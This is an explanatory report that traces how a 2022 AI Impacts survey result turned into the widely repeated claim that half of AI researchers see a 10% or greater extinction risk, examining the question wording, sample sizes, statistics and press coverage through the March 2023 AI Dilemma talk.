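# The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction: where it came from and how it spread

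## The claim and what is needed to check it

In 2023, speakers, essayists and journalists widely repeated the claim that half of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Its best-known wording comes from *The AI Dilemma*, a talk that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave in San Francisco on 9 March 2023. They told their audience that "50% of AI researchers believe there's a 10% or greater chance" of human extinction "from our inability to control AI".

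The figure comes from one question in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI), where the median answer was 10%. The Center for Humane Technology cites the survey under its video of the talk. Critics dispute the claim because only 162 people answered the question, all of them authors at two conferences, and because the question also covered outcomes other than extinction. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the claim simply false in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*.

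The claim is about what researchers answered, so checking it can show whether their answers were reported accurately, but not whether they were right about the danger from AI.

AI Impacts, which ran the survey, is a small research project on the future of AI, founded in 2014 by Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. It says it is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, which is concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It says it aims to improve understanding of the likely effects of human-level AI, and it writes for researchers, philanthropists and policy-makers. According to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*, its main funders by July 2022 were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given more than $450,000, Open Philanthropy (more than $180,000) and Effective Altruism Funds ($75,000). Several of these backers belong to effective altruism,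 a movement that tries to put resources where they do the most good and that counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect this money influenced the framing of the questions. The funding is a reason to read the questions closely, but it is not proof that any particular answer is wrong.

### The parts of the claim

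A claim like this combines six pieces of information: who was asked, how many answered, what event they judged, what would cause it, over what period, and what share of people gave a certain probability. A writer can change one of these and the sentence will still sound like the same statistic. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), a New York Times essay published two weeks after the talk, Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari changed three of them. They described the respondents as "over 700 top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies, included disempowerment as well as extinction in the event, and gave the cause as future AI systems in general.

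The phrase "AI researchers" has no clear boundary. AI Impacts sent its survey to people who had published in 2021 at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), two of the largest conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data. Someone who has published at either one has done technical work that passed review, but may be a student with a first paper and need not have thought much about the long-run future. Other AI specialists publish elsewhere. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that even a later and wider round of the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

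"How many" could mean the number of people invited to take the survey, the number who answered any part of it, or the number who answered the question at issue. The talk's sentence includes none of these numbers. The essay's "over 700" is the number who answered any part of the survey, but the essay uses it for a question that 162 people answered.

The event in the survey question was "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment here would mean that people survive but permanently lose most of their power over their own future. Writers on the subject often group such outcomes together. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article, includes both extinction and irrecoverable collapse short of it in the category of existential risk. But an answer to the combined question doesn't show how likely the respondent thought extinction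 alone was. Someone who answers 10% might put 9% on disempowerment and 1% on extinction, or the reverse. AI Impacts concedes in its *FAQ*, a defence of its survey methods, that the share of literal extinction in these answers is unclear and may be low.

The stated causes also differ in breadth. "Future AI advances" includes a catastrophe that people cause on purpose with an AI system that obeys them, while "inability to control AI" does not. A person whose beliefs are consistent can't assign a higher probability to the narrower cause than to the wider one.

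The survey question had no time limit, which Weiss-Blatt counts among its faults. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over ten years and about 10% over 105 years, so a respondent with that yearly risk in mind could give either number, depending on the period they assumed. Adding "this century" or "in our lifetimes" therefore makes the claim stronger than the one respondents judged.

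### What a median of 10% means

The claim contains two percentages, a share of people (half) and a probability (10%), and readers easily run them together. Suppose that eleven people each give their probability of extinction, and that the answers in order are:

0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 40%

The median is the middle answer, here the sixth, which is 10%. Six of the eleven people gave 10% or more. In any set of answers, at least half are equal to or above the median, because the middle answer has as many after it as before it and none of those after it is lower. (With an even number of answers, the median is midway between the two middle ones, and the rule still holds.) "Half gave a 10% or greater chance" is therefore a fair rendering of a median of 10%, but "half gave more than 10%" would be wrong here, because only four of the eleven did.

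Nobody in this group expects extinction. Even the most worried person puts its probability at 40%, and so thinks survival more likely. Reporting that "10% of researchers expect extinction" would confuse the probability researchers assign to extinction with the share of researchers who expect it. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns against the same mistake with another of its survey questions, explaining that the median is the view of the researcher in the middle of the range of opinion.

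The median also doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. If the last person in the row changes from 40% to 100%, the mean (the sum of the answers divided by eleven) rises from 13% to about 18%, but the median stays at 10%. However, changing one answer near the middle can move the median. If one of the two people at 10% says 5% instead, the median drops to 5%, and only five of the eleven are left at 10% or more. People tend to choose round numbers when they estimate a probability, so many answers may be exactly 10%, and a few of them can then determine whether "half" is accurate.

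### Who answers, and which questions they see

The response rate of a survey is the share of invited people who answer it. When the rate is low, readers worry that the many people who did not answer might think differently, but they cannot tell from the rate alone whether this is so. Suppose surveyors write to 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 would give extinction a 10% chance or more and 600 would give it less. If one in five of each group replies, the surveyors receive 80 answers from the more worried group and 120 from the rest, and they correctly report 40%. If one in four of the more worried group and one in six of the rest reply, they receive 100 answers from each and wrongly report that half of researchers see at least a 10% chance. The response rate is 20% in both cases. This error is called non-response bias, and it arises only when people's opinions are correlated with whether they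 answer.

Whether a response rate is low depends on the kind of survey. AI Impacts cites an analysis by Hamilton (2003) of 199 surveys, which had a median response rate of 26%. Larger mailings tended to have lower rates, and the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was around 10%.

Bias can enter when people open a survey but skip a question or give up, and when people never take part. Surveyors can count the first group but usually know nothing about the views of the second. A few people who turned down the 2023 round of ESPAI explained why to Scientific American. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the viewpoint of people who already fear AI. Enough refusals for that reason would push the results toward alarm. Mitchell ignored her invitation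 because she seldom answers strangers who ask her to do more work. She guessed that this habit leaves a survey with more junior people and more people who are keen to be heard. It is hard to say whether that would raise or lower the estimates of extinction risk. Surveyors can limit the problem by paying respondents, sending reminders and keeping the invitation vague about the topic. AI Impacts reports doing all three but admits that the bias is hard to eliminate.

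A question can also get few answers because few respondents were shown it. To fit many questions into a short survey, surveyors may show each question to only a random subset of respondents. Suppose the 200 people who replied in the example above each receive one of four questions. Each question then gets about 50 answers, although no one skipped anything. Dividing those 50 by the 1,000 invitations gives 5%, which doesn't separate people who ignored the survey from people who replied but weren't shown the question. Mathias Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, did this division for the ESPAI question and arrived at "a response rate of 4 percent", but AI Impacts had given respondents random subsets of its questions. Dividing the answers by the number of people who saw the question shows whether people skipped it.

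Because chance alone decides who sees which question, the 50 are a random sample of the 200, but a smaller sample is more likely to differ from the whole group by chance. For a share near one half, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of answers. That is about 14 percentage points either way for 50 answers and about 8 for 162. The size of the population hardly affects this margin. Weiss-Blatt compares the number of respondents who gave 10% or more with the hundreds of thousands of AI researchers in the world, but 162 people drawn at random from all of those researchers would give a usable, if rough, estimate. The more serious problem is that the 162 were a random part of the people who replied, who came from the authors at two conferences. Assigning questions at random does not correct a bias in who replied.

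### A probability for an event that has never happened

An airline engineer can estimate the risk of a crash from records of past flights. Human extinction has no such record. Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* notes the same problem for future technologies in general, for which researchers often ask experts instead. The experts give a personal probability, a measure of how strongly they believe something. A person who says 10% is about as confident of the event as of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

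Personal probabilities can be tested in some ways. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on many days is doing well if it rains on about one in ten of them. Nobody can build up a record like that for extinction, and if humanity survives, the person who said 10% and the person who said 0.1% can both maintain that they were right. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) says that there is no scientific way to determine the odds and that p(doom), the popular shorthand for such a figure, is a best guess.

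It is also unclear what respondents mean by the number they give. People who seldom think in probabilities may enter a small whole number for something they consider nearly impossible. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely to matter much, because someone with a minuscule chance in mind would more naturally put 0% or 1%. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* questioned whether survey answers reflect what people believe all things considered. A researcher might reach 10% by following an argument on its own terms, but act as if the figure were far lower because the whole argument could be mistaken.

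Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and would rather see money go to research on each risk. AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are not very reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates, but it gives two reasons for collecting them. First, people had often asserted that nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and even rough guesses can refute that. Second, governments have to decide how to treat the technology before better evidence exists, so they rely on somebody's guess in any case. The first argument holds as long as a reasonable cross-section of the field answered honestly. The second holds only if the respondents also know something about the question that others do not, because otherwise their guesses are not worth using in policy.

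## The 2022 survey and how the 10% figure arose

### The surveys of 2016 and 2019

The first round of ESPAI, in 2016, included only one question about AI's long-run effect on humanity, and it mentioned extinction only as an example. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran that round with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. The team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of ICML or NeurIPS (then called NIPS). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of them (21%) replied.

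The question assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. Respondents divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst effect was 5%. The other medians were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral and 10% for bad on balance. The five medians add up to only 80% because each was calculated separately and can come from a different respondent. Later rounds kept this question, called the outcomes question below.

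The survey invitation did not mention extinction. AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* reports that the invitation referred to "progress in the field" and offered money, and that three quarters of the people who agreed to take the survey reached the outcomes question. To check for non-response bias, Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of 399 authors who had not replied. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents, which fits Margaret Mitchell's guess that such surveys attract more junior people. The team considered the differences small. The comparison covered careers and backgrounds, so it couldn't show whether the two groups held different opinions about AI.

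Zhang and Dafoe, with five new co-authors, asked researchers a similar question in 2019, and the median answer for the worst outcome was 2%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team wrote to all 2,652 authors at the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences, and 20% replied. The team also wrote to the 352 people who had answered in 2016, and 84 replied. Across both groups, 373 people answered the question about outcomes.

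It is not clear why this median was lower. Zhang's team asked the newly invited authors to imagine machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Such machines would be less capable than HLMI and may seem less dangerous. However, the people from 2016 got the original definition, and the team found no significant difference between the two groups in how good or bad they expected the overall effect to be. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the 2016 group was small and an overall rating can hide a difference in how likely each group thought the worst outcome was. AI Impacts regards much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable with its own, since answers to such questions can change a lot with the wording.

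### How AI Impacts ran the 2022 survey

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in the summer of 2022 with almost the same questions. It randomly divided everyone who had published at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in 2021 between its own survey and one that another group was running, then looked for the email addresses of those in its share. It contacted about 4,271 people and accepted answers from 12 June to 3 August. It received 738 responses, some of them incomplete, for a response rate of 17%. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had encouraged the project but did not pay for it as planned because FTX went bankrupt.

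Grace tried several versions of the invitation. Some carried the name or logo of Oxford University, the Future of Humanity Institute (an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or AI Impacts, and some carried none. AI Impacts reports that the different combinations of logos all drew replies from 8% or 9% of people, and that repeated reminders raised the rate to about 17%. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to reply to an institute that shares their concern, its logo should have drawn more replies. Grace cautions that this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation.

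The survey's opening page describes a study of progress in AI that takes about 15 minutes, and it asks for "current best guesses". It does not mention risk. The AI Impacts questionnaire then has seven numbered parts:

1. when HLMI will exist, or when machines will be able to do every job
2. whether progress will speed up sharply once HLMI exists
3. the outcomes question
4. what has driven progress in AI, how the respondent's own area has advanced, or how the respondent's views compare with those of other researchers
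5. when AI will manage particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel
6. AI safety
7. the respondent's background and work

The two questions that explicitly mention extinction come between parts 6 and 7 of the questionnaire. It is 42 pages long in full, but each person saw only a random selection of the questions. People who had taken part in 2016 or 2019 also got their old questions again, so that AI Impacts could compare their answers over time. The random selection is the main reason only about a fifth of the 738 respondents answered each extinction question.

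The order of the questions could have affected the answers. Part 6 had two versions. One presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, and may ruin things people value if its goals leave them out. The other asked how much priority society should give to AI safety research, and listed "long-term existential risks" among its examples. Respondents who reached the extinction page after either version had just read about dangers from AI, which may have raised their estimates. Many had also estimated the probability of "extremely bad" outcomes in part 3, and may have been inclined to repeat that number. AI Impacts did not test for either effect.

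### Three questions and their results

Grace wrote the two extinction questions because the outcomes question now seemed too vague. It gave extinction only as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so the term could also include a lasting worldwide dictatorship. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which announced the results, Grace (2022) explained that the levels of badness in the old question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect".

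Both new questions asked for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment and differed only in the cause. One, called the broad question here, gave the cause as "future AI advances". The other, the control question, gave it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". No respondent saw both. The 10% in the claim is the median answer to the control question.

| Question | Event | Answers | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more | Share at 0% |
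|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | An "extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming that HLMI exists | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% | 25% |
| Broad | Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | under half | – |
| Control | Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | over half | – |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the numbers of answers and the means for the broad and control questions. AI Impacts' 2022 results page gives the shares of answers at 10% or more and at 0% for the outcomes question only. "Under half" and "over half" follow from the medians.

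All three means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. On the control question, the lower and upper quartiles (the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ordered answers) were 29 points apart. The upper quartile was therefore at least 29%, so about a quarter of the group put the risk at roughly 30% or more. On the outcomes question, the median was the same as in 2016, but the mean rose from 9% to 14%. The lower half of the answers lay between 0% and 5% in both years, so most of that rise must have come from higher answers in the upper half.

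The outcomes question asks people to assume that HLMI will exist, so it is not interchangeable with the other two. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that HLMI will ever exist and, if it does, a 5% chance of an extremely bad effect. Their probability of an extremely bad effect from HLMI is 0.8 × 5%, or 4%, and they would have to add any risk from less capable AI to get the total risk from AI.

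Grace concluded from the new medians that people answering the old question had not simply been counting lesser disasters as "extremely bad". If they had, a question limited to extinction and disempowerment should have drawn lower numbers, and it did not. The inference is reasonable, but the order of the questions weakens it, because some people may have repeated their earlier answer.

Some of the later confusion can be traced to how AI Impacts presented these results. The headings on its results page were "Extinction from AI" and "Extinction from human failure to control AI", although both questions included disempowerment. In her announcement, Grace called them questions "about human extinction explicitly" and put the full wording in footnotes. She also used "x-risk" (existential risk) for the event in the control question and "human extinction" for the same event in the broad question.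 One reader said the two medians had not seemed surprising at first, because existential risk is the wider category, and suggested using one term for both.

The results page also didn't say how many people answered each of the new questions. The only number of respondents it gave was 738, so a journalist who found the 10% median there could easily take it for the view of all 738. A reader in 2022 had to open the dataset AI Impacts released with the results to learn that 162 people had answered the question behind that median. The summary at the top of the page gave the 5% median and the 48% from the outcomes question but left out the 10%.

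### Why the narrower question drew the higher median

The broad question covers every catastrophe that the control question covers, and more, so anyone who gives 10% to the control question should give at least 10% to the broad one. Yet the median for the broad question was only 5%. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. But if two random groups had similar and consistent beliefs, the median for the broad question would be lower only by chance.

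AI Impacts suggests two explanations. The first is noise. Even groups drawn at random from the same people will differ a little, and Grace noted that the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. On the outcomes question, for example, the median of the 559 answers is the 280th. About 268 people (48%) gave 10% or more, so the median would have doubled from 5% to 10% if about a dozen more had done so.

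The same can happen with the broad and control questions. A median of 5% among 149 people means that at most 74 of them, or 49.7%, gave 10% or more. For the control question, at least 82 of 162 people, or 50.6%, almost certainly did, for a reason given below. The shares of people who gave 10% or more could therefore differ by only about one percentage point, even with medians of 5% and 10%.

The means are a better basis for comparing the groups than the medians, which jump from one round number to the next. The means differ by 4.8 points. The standard deviations, which measure the spread of answers in each group, were 22.1 points for the broad question and 26.2 for the control question. The standard error of the difference, or the typical size of a gap due to chance, is therefore √(22.1²/149 + 26.2²/162), or about 2.7 points. The observed gap is about 1.75 times as large. If the two questions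 would have had the same mean among all respondents, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. The 2022 gap could therefore be due to chance, but much larger groups gave the same medians of 5% and 10% in 2023, which makes chance less convincing as the whole explanation.

The second explanation is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. In an experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman with a history of political activism. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail made the description fit her better but made it less probable. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" may work in the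 same way. It suggests a story that many people know from films and from arguments like Russell's, while "future AI advances" suggests no particular story.

The grammar of the control question allows another explanation, which AI Impacts does not mention. Some respondents may have taken the loss of control for granted and estimated only the chance that it would end in catastrophe. Someone who sees a 30% chance that humans lose control of AI, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if they do, should answer 9%, but would answer 30% on this reading. AI Impacts says it tests questions by having people think aloud while they answer, which should catch some misunderstandings of this kind. The published results do not show how often this misreading occurred.

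If the heuristic or the misreading affected the answers, the 10% overstates what the group believed. But the 5% could also be too low, because people who read a general phrase like "future AI advances" may think of only a few ways for things to go wrong and so underestimate the total risk. The inconsistency shows that at least one of the medians depends on wording or chance, but not which one. Anyone who wanted a figure for the overall risk from AI had at least as much reason to quote the 5%, because only the broad question was about that risk.

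### How firm the "half" is

The standard error for a share near one half among 162 answers is 3.9 percentage points by the usual formula, which gives a 95% margin of about 7.7 points. The result is therefore compatible with a share of about 42% to 58% among all the conference authors who were willing to reply.

The outcomes question has a narrower range because more people answered it. The standard error of its 48% is about 2.1 points, so the range is about 44% to 52%. "Nearly half gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome" would have been similar to the claim but based on more than three times as many answers. The writer would also have had to explain what "extremely bad" meant.

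A similar calculation gives a 95% range for the median of the larger group. If the 162 answers are sorted from lowest to highest, that range runs from roughly the 69th answer to the 94th. If some of the answers from the 69th upward are 5%, another random group of the same size could well have had a median of 5%, and the claim would not have included the 10% figure.

The exact number of people who answered 10% or more is also uncertain. One fact-check gives it as 81 of 162, exactly half, but this figure was probably inferred from the median, not counted. The median of 10% is the average of the 81st and 82nd answers, ranked from lowest to highest. If exactly 81 people gave 10% or more, the 81st answer was below 10%, so the 82nd must have been above it, and nobody answered exactly 10%. That is very unlikely, because people estimating a probability mostly prefer round numbers. The 81st and 82nd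 answers were far more likely both 10%, in which case at least 82 people gave 10% or more. The true number could be much higher, depending on how many people ranked below the middle also answered 10%.

The same preference for round numbers makes the difference between "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" important. If the 81st and 82nd answers were both 10%, at most 80 of the 162 people, or 49%, gave more than 10%. The upper quartile shows that at least about a quarter did. Changing "10% or greater" to "greater than 10%" therefore turns a true statement about this group into one that is almost certainly false, possibly by a wide margin.

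A survey in the summer of 2022 asked people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before how likely it was that humans' inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer among the 162 people who answered this question was 10%.

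## First citations, August 2022 to mid-March 2023

### How AI Impacts presented the result

AI Impacts put its results page online on 3 August 2022, the day it stopped accepting answers, and Grace announced the results on its blog the next day. Both the page and the post begin with a forecast of when machines will match human workers. Grace reported that the combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 37 years, by 2059. The 2016 survey's forecast was 2061, then 45 years away, so the expected wait had shortened by eight years.

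The danger to humanity came second in Grace's announcement. Under the label "P(extremely bad outcome)=5%", she gave the median from the outcomes question and added that 48% of respondents had answered at least 10% and another 25% had answered 0%. The 10% median came third, under the label "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%", and she did not present it as the main finding. She called it "weirdly" higher than the 5% from the outcomes question, and thought the most interesting thing was probably that both numbers were very high.

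The announcement also omits the number of respondents and the response rate, so a journalist who read only that blog post could not have reported either. Both figures are on the AI Impacts results page, in a methods section before the results.

Some early readers raised doubts that critics would later raise in public. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had analysed the data for AI Impacts, copied the announcement to the EA Forum in *2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022). Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the 2019 survey, asked there whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's logo had affected who responded. Stein-Perlman replied that he did not think the team had data on selection bias and could not think of a good way to measure it. Anderljung suggested comparing the backgrounds of respondents and non-respondents, then checking whether any trait that differed was associated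 with particular answers. He said two of his co-authors, Baobao Zhang and Noemi Dreksler, had done some of this work for the 2019 survey. AI Impacts later published the reply rates for invitations with different logos, which bear on Anderljung's question but do not settle it.

On LessWrong, a forum where many people write about the dangers of AI, much of the discussion under Grace's announcement was about the HLMI dates. One commenter attributed the gap between the 5% and 10% medians to wording. The commenter thought few people who work on AI had ever spent even 10 to 20 seconds considering that a very capable system might be hard to control. If so, many respondents first came across the idea in the control question itself, just as they had to give a number.

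Another commenter wanted the statistics recalculated without the people who had answered 0% or 100%, arguing that nobody can be certain about such things. A member of the survey team replied that people round their answers. The team member would use whole numbers if asked to divide 100% among five outcomes, and would probably put 0% on one or two of them. The 25% who gave the worst outcome a 0% chance may therefore include people who considered it very unlikely but possible.

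AI Impacts returned to the outcomes question on 8 March 2023, the day before Harris and Raskin gave their talk. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* again starts from the 5% median, then shows every respondent's answer in a chart. Grace found one change since 2016 most notable. The share of people who put at least 50% on the worst outcome had risen from 3% to 9%, or about 50 of the 559 who answered. The post also gives the average probability for each outcome:

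| Long-run effect of HLMI | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% |
| Good on balance | 30% | 26% |
| Neutral | 20% | 18% |
| Bad on balance | 14% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 14% |

The 2016 averages are from the AI Impacts results page. Respondents had become more pessimistic, but on average they still gave the two good outcomes a combined 50% chance and the two bad ones 31%.

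Below the chart, Grace warned readers not to mistake "median 5%" for the share of researchers who expect a disaster. Because that mistake makes the result look milder than it is, she added that nearly half of the respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. She repeated her view that many people had something as bad as extinction in mind, and cited the medians of 5% and 10% from the two new questions without saying which median belonged to which question. This post also omits the number of respondents.

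The first version of the results page listed medians and means without explaining them. By 26 May 2023, AI Impacts had added a note that at least half of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. It added no such note to the 10% median, although by then that was the figure people were quoting.

### "Nearly half" in Vox and The New York Times

The web page with Grace's announcement lists 52 trackbacks, which are automatic notices that another site has linked to it. Judging by their titles, 37 come from three Vox articles and copies of those articles on other sites. Two of the three appeared in 2022, one about the growth of effective altruism and the other about longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is a moral priority. The survey thus entered the general press partly through coverage of a movement that had helped to fund AI Impacts. Trackbacks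 are a poor measure of readership, however, because many of the copies are on obscure sites and many publishers do not send such notices. They also do not show what an article's writer took from the survey.

Kelsey Piper quoted the result in late 2022 in a Vox article, *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating*. She used the outcomes question and wrote that 48% of respondents saw a "10 percent or greater chance" of the worst effect. She gave the share and the threshold correctly and quoted the name of the answer category, including its example of human extinction. JakubK reproduced her sentence on the EA Forum in *New AI risk intro from Vox*. JakubK recommended the article and called the statistic "quite eye-catching", but pointed out that 25% of respondents had put the chance at zero. Grace's announcement gives the 25% figure directly after the 48%, so a writer who took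 the 48% from there would have seen both.

The same result had appeared in The New York Times by 8 December 2022, about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *A Smarter Robot*, published in the paper's flagship daily newsletter, The Morning, German Lopez (2022) wrote that "nearly half" of machine-learning researchers in "one survey" saw a 10% or greater chance of an extremely bad outcome. He did not name the survey or give its sample size or response rate. Like Piper, he quoted the worst answer category but not the question.

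Lopez probably got the figure from Vox. That part of the newsletter links to two Vox articles and not to AI Impacts, and his phrase "10 percent or greater chance" is also Piper's, whereas AI Impacts had written "at least 10% chance". If so, he was already quoting the survey second-hand four months after its publication. The figure lost little accuracy, because "nearly half" is a fair way to write 48%.

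His next sentence goes further: "These are people saying that their life's work could destroy humanity." "Could" is reasonable for a 10% chance, but the answer category gave extinction only as an example, so some respondents may have been thinking of a lesser catastrophe. The question was also about machines that outperform people at every task, which many of them were not trying to build. Someone who had published on medical imaging, for instance, could fear such machines without thinking their own work would lead to them.

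### Klein's column and the control question

AI Impacts kept a list of notable citations on its results page, which had ten entries by late May 2023. Most of the press pieces listed came out after the talk by Harris and Raskin. Samuel's Vox article on slowing down AI dates from 20 March 2023, according to HOLO's *Safety First! Sigal Samuel Argues for Slowing Down the AI Arms Race* (2023). Wallace-Wells's *A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us* (2023) followed in The New York Times on 27 March, and Feldman's *Regulating AI Will Be Essential. And Complicated* (2023) on 2 April. The list includes a second newsletter by Lopez, from 21 April, but omits his December newsletter and Piper's article, so the press noticed the survey earlier than the list suggests.

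The only newspaper column on the list from this earlier period is *This Changes Everything* (Klein, 2023), by Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist and co-founder of Vox. It appeared on 12 March 2023, three days after the talk. Klein quoted the control question in full, including the words about disempowerment, so readers could see exactly what event the respondents had judged. He then wrote, "The median reply was 10 percent," which correctly reports the figure as the median answer to that question.

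Klein described the respondents only as "A.I. experts" in "a 2022 survey". He did not give the number of answers or the response rate, or mention that a similar question about AI in general had a median answer of 5%. That question fits his column more closely, because the column is about the dangers of AI as a whole.

Klein then uses the survey result to describe the people who build AI. He says that he finds the 10% hard to fathom, although he has spoken to many people who put the probability even higher. He asks whether the reader would work on a technology that they thought had "a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity". His question leaves out disempowerment, so it assigns the whole 10% to extinction. It also treats the group's median answer as the belief of an individual who works on AI. As many as half of the respondents may have given a lower number, and the question does not apply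 to them.

A paragraph later, Klein also shifts to a different group, "the coders casting these spells", and describes his conversations with them. He has met these people since moving to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2018, while the survey went to authors at two conferences, wherever they lived and whatever they studied. The two groups overlap, but Klein does not distinguish between them. He never writes that AI researchers in general expect a 10% chance of extinction, and his explanation of why his contacts carry on covers only "many — not all" of them. Even so, a reader could easily conclude that the typical builder of AI sees a one in ten chance that it will kill everyone. The survey did not sample those builders, and none of its questions was about extinction alone.

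Klein asked his contacts why they work on something they consider so dangerous, and many said they felt a responsibility to bring this new form of intelligence into the world. His column reported only the survey's estimate of disaster. On average, though, respondents gave good outcomes a higher probability than bad ones, so many may simply have thought the work worth the risk.

The column also quotes Paul Christiano on how soon AI could transform the world, and Katja Grace on the excuses people make for not slowing it down. Klein introduces Christiano as a former key member of OpenAI who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Grace as "an A.I. safety researcher". He does not mention that the two founded AI Impacts, or that Grace ran the survey he had quoted. The connection does not make the 10% figure less accurate, because it was the respondents' answer. But a reader would probably have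 taken the survey and the two quotations for unrelated pieces of evidence.

### Where the details were lost

AI Impacts had already left some of the missing details out of its own summaries. In the outcomes question, it told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist. Its announcement described the question as being about "the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity" and didn't mention the assumption. Piper shortened this to the effects of AI, and Lopez, in a newsletter about ChatGPT, to the potential effects of AI. As a result, readers could apply an estimate about machines that can do every job to the chatbot they had just tried. The number of respondents also disappeared, since neither of Grace's posts included it.

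The journalists left out the researchers who saw little or no danger. AI Impacts had reported the 48% and the 25% together, which showed wide disagreement in the field. Readers who saw only the 48% learned that many researchers were worried, but not that a quarter of those surveyed put the risk at zero. Klein's use of the median had the same effect, because a median doesn't show how far apart the answers are.

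Piper, Lopez and Klein each matched the right figure to the right question, and none of them changed "at least 10%" to "more than 10%" or confused the share of researchers with the probability. Until the talk, "nearly half" had described answers to the outcomes question, and Grace had reported only a median for the control question. Harris and Raskin's sentence has the "10% or greater chance" of the Vox and Times versions, but the cause it gives, "our inability to control AI", comes from the control question. They cannot have taken it from Klein, whose column came out three days later. They may have combined a phrase from the press with a figure from the results page, or worked out that a median of 10% means half of the answers were at least that high.

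## The AI Dilemma talk and the New York Times essay, March 2023

### The talk and its audiences

In early 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin were best known for their part in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix film about the harms of social media. The Center for Humane Technology says that people inside the AI industry then came to it with concerns about their field. Harris and Raskin turned those concerns into a slide presentation, which they showed to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

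The recording is of a talk they gave at a private gathering in San Francisco on 9 March 2023. The Center for Humane Technology describes the audience as "leading technologists and decision-makers" who could influence the future of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the speakers.

More than a hundred people from media, government, philanthropy and business attended the New York event, according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*. One of them was Steven Levy of Wired, who reported on it in "How to Start an AI Panic" in March 2023. Levy criticized the speakers' rhetoric as sensationalist and likened it to the tone of *The Social Dilemma*. The event must have taken place by the end of March for Levy to report on it that month, although The Daily Beast places it a month after the March 2023 open letter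 calling for a pause in AI development.

In San Francisco, Harris brought up the survey about five minutes into the talk. He had just said that people in the industry thought companies were releasing language models irresponsibly, and he offered the survey as a reason to believe them. According to the Harris and Raskin transcript, he called it "a stat that took me by surprise", gave the sentence about extinction, and then repeated it. The second time, he left out extinction and said only "a 10% or greater chance from humans' inability to control AI". He repeated the full sentence about 45 minutes later. The online video also starts with a clip of it, before Wozniak's introduction, so anyone who watches to the end hears the figure four times. Harris never named the survey or said how many people had answered.

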